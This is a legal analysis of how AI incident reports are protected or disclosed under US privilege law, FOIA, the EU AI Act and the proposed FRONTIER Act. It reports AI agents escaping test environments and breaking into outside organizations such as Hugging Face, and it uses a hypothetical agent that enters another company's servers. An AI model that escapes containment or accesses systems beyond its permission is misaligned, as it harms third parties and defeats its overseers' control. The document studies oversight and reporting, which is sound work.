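Rule 501's exception for state law covers only civil cases, so a California privilege would not bind a federal grand jury. Even a privilege in the state's constitution may not be enough to protect the reports there. As Scalia recalled, the Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Gillock* (1980) to apply a privilege for Tennessee legislators in a federal prosecution, although Tennessee's constitution guaranteed it in state criminal cases. Federal judges can choose to respect a state's promise of secrecy. A brief in Vincent Chiarella's insider-trading case, published by the SEC Historical Society (1979), argued that some had done so for information given to state agencies. But A's staff couldn't know in advance whether a judge would respect California's promise.

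The outcome would probably be similar if the FTC subpoenaed A. The FTC would ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena under federal law, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did against the University of Pennsylvania.

Company B might also sue in another state's courts, which have their own privilege rules and their own ways of deciding whether to apply California's. Some might protect the report. Texas, for example, has a rule much like Hawaii's. Texas Evidence's *Rule 502. Required Reports Privileged By Statute* protects a required report "if a law requiring a return or report to be made so provides". Because the rule doesn't expressly require a Texas law, Company A could argue that it covers a report that California requires and makes privileged, but a Texas judge might well read it more narrowly.

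### What a state can do, and what needs Congress

A state has the most control over its own officials. California, for example, can stop Cal OES from sharing reports and forbid its Attorney General to use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. A state can also create a privilege for its own courts, and federal courts would generally follow that privilege when they hear only claims under that state's law.

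A non-waiver clause for the lawyer's memo would be less reliable. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 sometimes lets state law decide whether a disclosure gave up the lawyer-client privilege, but only for disclosures made "in a state proceeding". For federal disclosures, the rule also covers those made "to a federal office or agency". It has no matching words for state agencies, so a federal judge could easily conclude that sending a memo to Cal OES is not a disclosure "in a state proceeding".

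A state could avoid the privilege problem by changing the negligence claim. If California limited a developer's liability under California law, a federal court hearing a claim under that law would have to apply the limit. But the limit would amount to partial immunity for the developer's conduct, and it would not affect the hacking claim or a claim under another state's law.

Only Congress can make a privilege apply in every federal case, because a federal statute overrides Rule 501. Congress has created a privilege for medical reviews at military and veterans' hospitals, as the Fourth Circuit noted when it refused to recognize one for Virmani's hospital. Congress can also bind state courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). A federal privilege for AI incident reports could therefore protect A's analysis from Company B in federal or state court, and from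 a grand jury or the FTC if Congress chose to include them.

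## The EU AI Act and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach

A privilege enacted by Congress would bind American courts but not the European Union, where OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face breach. The office that received the report can fine OpenAI under the EU's AI Act.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organizations during tests, also informed the Commission. According to a news report carried by Euronext, officials said both companies had come to them before going public and that the Commission might "need to follow up more formally".

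The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

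OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The second set of replies arrived on November 24. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this the next day but refused to disclose the number of incidents, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

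The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Fischer and Presta both describe these steps as an investigation. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission has not found either company in breach of the Act.

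### Two duties to report

Two articles of the AI Act require reports of a "serious incident". Article 55 covers providers (the Act's word for developers) of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

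| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
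| Does it apply now? | Yes, since August 2025; the Commission can fine violations since August 2026 | Probably not before December 2027 |

The European Commission originally said that the reporting duty in Article 73 would apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. For example, Uuk gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for the duty to assess some of these systems' effects on fundamental rights. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may not have moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that say which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Until those rules apply, a provider probably has nothing to report under Article 73.

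None of this affects Developer A, which trains general-purpose models and so falls under Article 55. Article 55 requires only that a report contain "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Under the Code, a report should include the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and a root cause analysis, including any failure of the safeguards. The company should then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

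So the Code calls for the engineer's analysis, which California law does not. The AI Office would learn more from A than Cal OES would, but A would hand over the document that could harm it most.

The Code is not binding law. Under Article 55, a company can rely on it to show compliance, and a company that hasn't signed must show that it complies by other adequate means. But a company that signed the Code and then left the root cause out of its report would have difficulty explaining why.

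### Did OpenAI have to report?

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system must malfunction or be involved in an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
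- serious harm to property or the environment

The breach killed and injured nobody, and Fischer and Presta think it arguably produced none of the other results listed in the Act's definition either. The best arguments for a duty to report would rely on fundamental rights or property. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a break-in that exposed such data might qualify, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose any. Damage to a company's servers or data might count as serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't say so. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticized.

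The Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines on general-purpose models say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach involving the model. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

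Arguably, the Act did not apply at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to these activities. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act could apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face serves customers in the EU.

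Scannell's reading of the text is simpler. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI planned for the agents to reach Hugging Face. The Commission's best answer may be that it is judging how OpenAI manages risk across its business, including for models already on the market. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources made a version of this argument, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

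The uncertainty has already affected reporting. OpenAI filed no formal report on a more recently discovered incident, known as RubyGems after a public repository of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have concluded that this one was not severe enough, or it may have become more cautious about formal reports, and the public facts don't show which.

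### Whom Article 78 binds

Article 78 contains the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and Article 55 applies them to incident reports. Article 78(1) requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and any other person "involved in the application of this Regulation" to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in carrying out their tasks. The last category would include an outside expert whom the AI Office hires to test a model.

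This wording is better for Developer A than California's because protection under Article 78 depends on how the authority obtained the information, not on how serious the incident was. Even if A had no duty to report its agent's escape, the AI Office would have received the report in the course of its work and would have to keep it confidential. The same should apply to a report of a near miss.

Paragraph 1 then names the interests that confidentiality must protect "in particular":

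- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings
- classified information

Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive makes exceptions to the protection of trade secrets, including for journalism and for disclosing wrongdoing in the public interest. Two of the other interests that confidentiality protects belong to the authorities rather than to A. The AI Office has to keep A's report confidential partly so that it can investigate A without interference.

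Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must also protect the data against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. Security matters because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone trying to repeat the attack.

Paragraph 3 mostly concerns police, border and asylum authorities. It requires consultation before anyone discloses certain information about the high-risk systems these authorities use, and it would rarely affect Developer A.

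Paragraph 4 contains the main exceptions. Authorities can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings, including across borders. If A's agent had exploited a flaw in widely used software, for example, the AI Office could alert national authorities and the public. Article 78 also does not affect any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law, so a French or German prosecutor could still demand evidence from A. Paragraph 5 covers sharing information with countries outside the EU.

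All these rules concern what an authority does with information it has received. None of them gives A a right to withhold its own copy of the report, the logs or the engineer's analysis from anyone else, so Article 78 has the same gap as the secrecy clause in the 1961 census case.

### Reporting to the office that can fine

Article 78 also doesn't prevent the AI Office from using A's report against A. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently violating its duties. Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks and keeping the model secure. If the engineer wrote that staff had ignored warnings about the test environment, the Commission could cite that as evidence of negligence.

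According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear in its reporting template that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps A a little, because the Commission can't treat the filing itself as a confession. But A's report would still contain dates, decisions and causes that the Commission could use to prove a violation.

General EU law gives A two other defenses, both limited. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot force a company to give answers that would admit an infringement, though it can still demand facts and existing documents. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, A could refuse to answer "Why was your risk assessment inadequate?" but would probably have to hand over an analysis its engineer had already written.

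The other defense is legal privilege, which is narrower in Commission investigations than in American courts. In *AM&S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010), also competition cases, the Court of Justice protected only advice from independent lawyers entitled to practice in the European Economic Area. That rule would not protect Developer A's memo if it was written by an in-house lawyer, or by an outside lawyer qualified only in California. A should leave the memo out of the report, but under these rulings the Commission might be able to demand it anyway.

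EU aviation law gives reports protections that the AI Act lacks. Regulation 376/2014 forbids authorities to use reports of safety occurrences to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. It also requires member states not to bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only because someone reported them. This second rule is subject to national criminal law and has exceptions for willful misconduct and gross disregard of an obvious risk.

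OpenAI briefed the Commission in July, and within five months Bloomberg was reporting preparations for a formal case. A lawyer advising another developer would notice that sequence and might recommend an accurate but short first report. The AI Office found the voluntary documents insufficient, which fits that pattern.

But fear of liability doesn't seem to have silenced OpenAI. In late August it published an official report on the failures behind the breach, which Washenko (2026) covers in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, and it let METR investigate. It also had little chance of keeping the breach secret, because Hugging Face was the victim. The threat of a fine is more likely to matter when only the developer knows about an incident, because the developer can then avoid scrutiny by saying nothing.

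Keeping the first report short also has limits as a strategy, because the AI Office can follow up with a formal request, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The threat of fines can therefore lead companies to disclose information as well as discourage them from doing so. But the AI Office has to know what to ask, and it has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

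In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for more capacity to check them. A ban on using incident reports to impose fines would be easier to defend if the AI Office had that capacity, because it could then prove a violation from an independent source.

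### Claimants in European courts

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software as a product, will also soon give some victims a new way to obtain evidence. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, so it cannot apply to product versions already on sale during the Hugging Face breach.

Company B couldn't use the Directive either, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. But a hobbyist could sue if A had released its agent to the public and the agent deleted the hobbyist's personal photographs from B's servers, because the Directive covers the destruction of data that a person doesn't use professionally. The hobbyist's claim would be harder if A was only testing the agent internally, because A might never have placed it on the market or put it into service.

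Under Article 9, the hobbyist would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order A to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If A refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, although A can try to rebut the presumption. This would partly solve the evidence problem that Cen and colleagues describe.

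Article 9 makes no exception for reports to regulators. The court must consider A's interest in its trade secrets and can restrict who sees them or how the parties use them, but these powers do not let it keep all the evidence from the hobbyist. The EU's 2014 directive on damages in competition cases has a stronger rule, which forbids national courts to order disclosure of the statements that cartel members make to regulators in return for leniency. The EU has not added a similar rule for AI incident reports.

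Company B would have to rely on the ordinary procedure of the country it sued in, which varies a great deal. German courts can order a party to produce documents, but generally only ones that someone in the case has specifically referred to, so B would need to know that the engineer's analysis existed. In France, a claimant with a legitimate reason can ask a judge to secure evidence before suing. Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have European subsidiaries, has discovery closer to the American form, and B could ask for whole categories of relevant documents. A could not cite Article 78 as a privilege in any of these countries.

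### Requests for the Commission's copy

A journalist in Europe would use Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The right therefore covers A's report.

The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It normally consults a company before deciding whether to release documents that came from it. It must release any part of a document that the exceptions don't cover. A journalist might therefore obtain the date of an incident and a short description, with the technical details blacked out.

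The outcome may depend on whether the Commission has opened an investigation. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a German energy company wanted the Commission's file on a cartel of equipment makers so that it could claim damages. The Court of Justice let the Commission presume, without examining each document, that releasing the file would harm the investigation and the companies' commercial interests. Company B would face the same presumption if the courts extended it to AI Act investigations.

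The Court took a different approach to documents that a company submits in ordinary dealings with a regulator. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), it upheld the agency's decision to release a drugmaker's clinical study report, with some redactions, because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. If A's incident report led to no investigation, it would look more like the drugmaker's study, and A would have to explain, passage by passage, what damage disclosure would do. Article 78 would strengthen A's position, but the courts have not yet decided how it fits with the right of access.

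### An American order for a European case

Company B might also sue in Europe and collect its evidence in California. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the United States Code lets a federal court order a person in its district to produce documents for use in a foreign proceeding. The foreign court or any "interested person", including a party to the case, can request the order. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a company suing either of them in Germany could use Section 1782 to get around the limits of German procedure.

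The leading case, *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), also involved the European Commission. AMD had complained to the Commission that Intel, a rival chipmaker, was abusing its market power. AMD then asked a federal court in California for documents Intel had produced in an unrelated American lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that section 1782 covers Commission proceedings and that AMD was an interested person because it had made the complaint. The Commission didn't need to have opened a formal case, as long as one was within reasonable contemplation. AMD also didn't have to show that it could have obtained the documents under EU law.

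Developers that build products on A's model might be in AMD's position. The AI Act lets them complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool. A complainant could ask a court in San Francisco for A's internal documents to submit to the AI Office.

The court could refuse. The Supreme Court said that judges should consider, among other things, whether the foreign body wants the help and whether the request tries to avoid foreign limits on gathering evidence. The Commission had told the Court that it did not want the documents AMD sought, and the trial court later denied AMD's request in full. A national court hearing B's damages claim might be more receptive.

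Section 1782 also forbids an order that would violate "any legally applicable privilege". If the AI Act made incident reports privileged, A could argue that this clause protected them. Article 78 creates no such privilege, so A would have to ask the judge to decline to issue the order out of respect for the EU's interest in confidential reporting.

That argument has worked before in an ordinary American lawsuit. In *In re Rubber Chemicals Antitrust Litigation* (2007), the federal court in San Francisco refused to make a company produce its communications with the Commission about a cartel, after the Commission objected that disclosure would harm its leniency program. A would need similar support, but could not be sure of getting it while the Commission was deciding whether to fine A.

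## The FRONTIER Act: public-records exemptions and trade secrets

California officials can refuse a journalist's request for an incident report. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace California's reporting duty with a federal one, but it has no clause that clearly keeps incident reports from journalists. Developer A would have to argue that its report contained business secrets, and that argument is weak for much of the report.

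Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. It was referred to committee the same day, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since then. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a September committee session on the bill and for new language on containing AI models. The committee could add the missing exemption along with that language.

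### What A would have to report

As in Illinois, every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had reason to believe one had occurred, but the report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A late report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. Unlike the state laws, the bill applies this penalty to frontier developers of every size.

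The bill also defines an incident more broadly than California does, because "loss of control" of a frontier model qualifies even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but an agent that leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers seems to fit. A's report was probably voluntary in California but would probably be compulsory under the bill.

An incident report under the FRONTIER Act needs to include only a few basic facts, as in California. But the Under Secretary can require more by regulation, and so could demand the engineer's analysis.

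Section 4(g) of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to create a channel through which developers and members of the public can report "confidentially", and to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". Employees of a developer could also use the channel, but the bill doesn't protect them from retaliation. Starting in 2028, Congress and the President would receive an annual summary of incidents with the details anonymized and aggregated.

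The bill also copies California's 24-hour warning to law enforcement about imminent risks to life, which would go outside the confidential channel.

### An exemption for assessments only

Under FOIA, a federal agency must release a record on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion to release them, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of material to withhold. A statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also specifically cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3, 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3).

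The FRONTIER Act mentions a FOIA exemption only once, in section 5(r). Section 5 requires the very largest developers to hire licensed outside organizations to assess how well the developers control catastrophic risk. Section 5(r) exempts the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives "pursuant to this section". Developers file incident reports under section 4, so that exemption doesn't cover them. Section 3 lets the Under Secretary write procedures for handling reports, but FOIA's Exemption 3 requires a statute, and a regulation can't substitute for one.

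After an incident, the Under Secretary can order a new assessment of a very large developer. If the assessors attached A's incident report to their own report, that copy would be exempt as supporting material, but the identical copy that A had filed under section 4 would not.

Section 4 doesn't mention FOIA, let alone Exemption 3, and a judge would notice that Congress wrote an exemption in the next section and left incident reports out of it. One could argue that Congress plainly meant to keep the reports secret, since it would make little sense to anonymize the annual summary if any journalist could request the originals. The omission may be a drafting mistake. The bill has others, such as references to lettered subsections of section 2, where the definitions are numbered. But courts rarely repair a mistake of this size.

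Even the exemption for assessments may not work, because section 5(r) cites FOIA as a whole (section 552) rather than Exemption 3 (section 552(b)(3)). Two federal appeals courts disagreed in December 2020 about how strictly to apply the 2009 rule. Both cases concerned a 2012 spending law that restricted the release of gun-trace data but did not cite Exemption 3. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit held that the law did not qualify under Exemption 3 because it lacked the citation. In *Everytown for Gun Safety v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives*, the Second Circuit held that the Congress of 2009 could not require a later Congress to use particular words if the later law's meaning was clear.

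Section 5(r) would survive under the Second Circuit's approach because it expressly exempts assessments from FOIA. The Ninth Circuit might also accept it, because the gun law was less explicit, but that court's rule, read literally, suggests it would not. FOIA lets requesters sue where they live, where the records are, or in Washington, D.C., so a reporter in San Francisco could sue in the stricter Ninth Circuit.

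A drafter could fix both problems in one sentence. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies that coordinate on safety, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would exempt the companies' notices to antitrust enforcers from section 552 and require officials to withhold them "without discretion" under section 552(b)(3). The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a competing House bill, also has an exemption clause.

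### Fifty possible copies

Section 4(i) of the FRONTIER Act lets each state's Attorney General opt in to receive incident reports. An Attorney General who opts in can also sue a developer for violating section 4, including by reporting late. The bill doesn't restrict how reports are used, so an Attorney General could use a developer's report as evidence in a case under the state's consumer protection law.

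The bill doesn't require the states to keep the reports confidential either. The need-to-know rule is an instruction to the Under Secretary, and FOIA covers only federal agencies, so a state's own records law would govern its copy even if the FOIA exemption were perfect. California's exemption for incident reports covers those submitted to Cal OES, not a federal report that the state's Attorney General received from the federal government. The Attorney General could probably refuse to release the report if it was part of an investigation. Other states have different exemptions, and in Florida only the legislature can create a new one, by a two-thirds vote of each house. A journalist can request a report from every state that opted in, and needs only one of them to release it.

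Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a state that receives protected infrastructure information from the federal government can't release it under a state records law. The FRONTIER Act could include a similar clause.

Section 9 of the bill would then override most of what the states have enacted. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Jay Obernolte describes the aim as one national standard instead of a patchwork. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the ban on enforcing such laws suggests that the bill is meant to cover existing ones.

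The states' records exemptions would survive because they impose no obligations on developers, but they would protect few new reports once developers no longer had to file them. A's report, which state law expressly exempts from disclosure, would instead fall under a federal law with no express exemption.

Section 9 does not affect Company B's negligence claim, because negligence law applies to everyone. A state could still create a privilege for incident reports in its own courts, by the same reasoning as for the records exemptions.

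### Exemption 4 and the grocery stores

Without Exemption 3, A would rely on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that someone gave the government.

The leading case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), began when a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating store had received from the food stamp program every year from 2005 to 2010. The department refused. The lower courts ordered it to release the figures because the stores had not shown that they would suffer substantial competitive harm, a test courts had used since 1974. A grocery trade association appealed after the department chose not to.

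The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test because it had no basis in FOIA's text. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is required. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

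This helps A, which keeps its internal investigations private and could treat the word "confidentially" in section 4(g) as the assurance. An older case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), helps even more. An advocacy group wanted reports on safety incidents at nuclear plants. The reports came from an industry institute that utilities had set up after the Three Mile Island accident, and the institute had given them to the regulator voluntarily. The full D.C. Circuit held that the regulator could withhold them because the institute did not customarily release such reports to the public.

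But A's information also has to be commercial. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), a case about suppliers of execution drugs, the D.C. Circuit held that information isn't commercial merely because its release might hurt a company's business. Under that decision, A's strongest objection to releasing the date of the break-in, that it would embarrass A and help people suing it, isn't enough to make the date commercial.

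The Commerce Department would also usually have to show that it can reasonably foresee harm to an interest Exemption 4 protects, as agencies relying on the exemption have had to do since 2016. A federal judge in Washington held in 2019 that this means harm to the submitter's economic or business interests. That reading brings back some of the inquiry that the Supreme Court removed, and not all judges have agreed with it.

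### What in A's report is a trade secret?

The D.C. Circuit defines a trade secret narrowly for FOIA purposes, as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its products and that resulted from innovation or substantial effort (*Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*, 1983). The table applies that definition to A's report.

| Part of the report | Likely a trade secret? | Why |
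|---|---|---|
| Design of the safeguards and monitoring | Yes | A spent effort developing it, and a competitor could copy it |
| Methods for protecting model weights | Often | They may be A's own engineering, though standard security practices would not count |
| Computer logs | In part | They may reveal A's tools, but they also record what the agent did to B |
| Engineer's analysis | In part | An explanation of how a safeguard works may qualify; a statement that staff ignored a warning does not |
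| Dates of the escape and its discovery | No | They describe an event, not a way of making anything |
| Harm to Company B | No | B knows about it and can tell anyone |
| Company B's name | No | The name has nothing to do with how A makes its models |

Company A could still try to withhold some of the remaining material as confidential commercial information, but FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A journalist would probably receive the dates, the victim and the harm, with much of the technical detail blacked out. Company B could file the same request and get an outline of the facts before suing, when it can't yet use discovery.

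The engineer's remark about the ignored warning would do A the most damage in court, but it has the least to do with competition. Exemption 4 protects secrets that a rival would want, so it can't replace a clause meant to encourage candor.

Some technical details also need protection even though they aren't trade secrets. A list of standard security settings that A had configured badly would interest an attacker, but it might not meet the D.C. Circuit's definition of a trade secret. The FRONTIER Act already recognizes cybersecurity and public safety as separate reasons for redacting published reports. A FOIA exemption for incident reports could do the same, so that A could protect the list without claiming it as a trade secret.

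### Suing to stop a release

Suppose the Commerce Department decides to release the whole report. Executive Order 12600 generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and to consider its objections. If the department rejected A's objections, A could sue to block the release.

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions generally permit an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. Chrysler, a defense contractor, had to give the government reports on its hiring of women and minorities. When outsiders requested the reports for one of its plants, Chrysler sued to keep them secret. Because the exemptions didn't require withholding, FOIA gave Chrysler no right to stop the release.

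The Court allowed companies to rely instead on the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute. Under that statute, a federal employee who discloses trade secrets or certain other business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. A company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, but it can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to have a court review the agency's decision. The court can then stop a release that the Trade Secrets Act forbids.

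In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. If A's safeguard design falls within that exemption, the department usually can't release it voluntarily. But a valid regulation based on another statute could authorize a release, so A would want to read the Under Secretary's regulations carefully.

The Trade Secrets Act doesn't bind state officials, so Company A would need a separate argument under state law against every Attorney General who held a copy. The Act also doesn't stop discovery in Company B's lawsuit.

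### When the government has to pay

Disclosure can also raise a constitutional question, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) held that trade secrets can be such property.

Monsanto had spent more than $23 million developing health, safety and environmental data on its pesticides. It gave the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) so it could sell the products. Monsanto sued after Congress changed the pesticide law in 1978 to let the EPA use a company's data when considering competitors' products and disclose much of the safety data to the public.

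The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and disclosure took nothing.
- From October 1972 through September 1978, the law let a company mark data as trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
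- From October 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA might use and disclose the data, and submitted them anyway. Disclosure on those terms was not a taking.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not get an order blocking disclosure, because it could ask for compensation afterward.

If the vague promise of "confidentially" in section 4(g) amounts to a guarantee, a later Congress that decided to publish old reports might therefore have to pay for any trade secrets in them. A clearer statute could avoid most of this cost by stating from the start that the date, the harm and a short description will be public, and that safeguard designs will not. The 1978 pesticide law similarly made safety data public while generally protecting manufacturing processes.

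Advance notice of disclosure may not always prevent a taking. Monsanto gained permission to sell a dangerous product in return for its data, but A gets nothing comparable for filing an incident report. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish. The companies had known the terms, but the judges in the majority still found a taking. Disclosing dates and descriptions of harm carries much less risk because they are unlikely to be trade secrets.

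xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is testing these limits in a challenge to California's training-data law, AB 2013. The law requires developers of any size to post high-level summaries of their training data, as the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) explains in answers about an earlier draft of the federal legislation. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets and force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment.

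In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He accepted that details about training data could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, differed from its competitors' in a way that the required summaries would reveal. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

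The earlier federal draft would have overridden AB 2013. The FRONTIER Act probably would not, because it displaces state disclosure rules only where they relate to catastrophic risk. xAI's case could therefore still matter even if Congress passed the bill. A developer that labeled a whole incident report a trade secret would have the same difficulty as xAI, because it would need to identify the secret.

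### Making an overbroad claim costly

Developer A will be tempted to mark every page confidential because it has 72 hours to file, its lawyers can't predict which details will matter, and it loses nothing by marking too much. An agency with few staff might then accept the markings to avoid a dispute.

The FRONTIER Act already partly addresses this for documents that developers must publish, such as the reports that accompany new models. A developer that redacts one of these must describe and justify the redaction in the published version, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. If the same rule applied to incident reports, A would have to explain why the date of the break-in was a trade secret, which it would struggle to do. A could give the explanation a few weeks after the first report, to avoid delaying the warning.

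For outside assessments, the bill also lets the Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state Attorney General challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and can read the full text in private. But journalists and victims have no right to request this review, and the bill doesn't specify what happens if the developer loses. The review would have some force if a losing developer were ordered to publish the withheld text within a fixed time.

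The bill's last check is its daily fines, which apply to any violation of section 4. That should include an unjustified redaction in a published report. The fines don't clearly apply to an exaggerated secrecy claim in an incident report, because the redaction rules cover only publications. Congress could extend them to such claims, preferably only when the developer knew the claim was baseless. Fining honest mistakes would give engineers another reason to leave out technical details.

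## The White House's reporting demand and its promise of leniency

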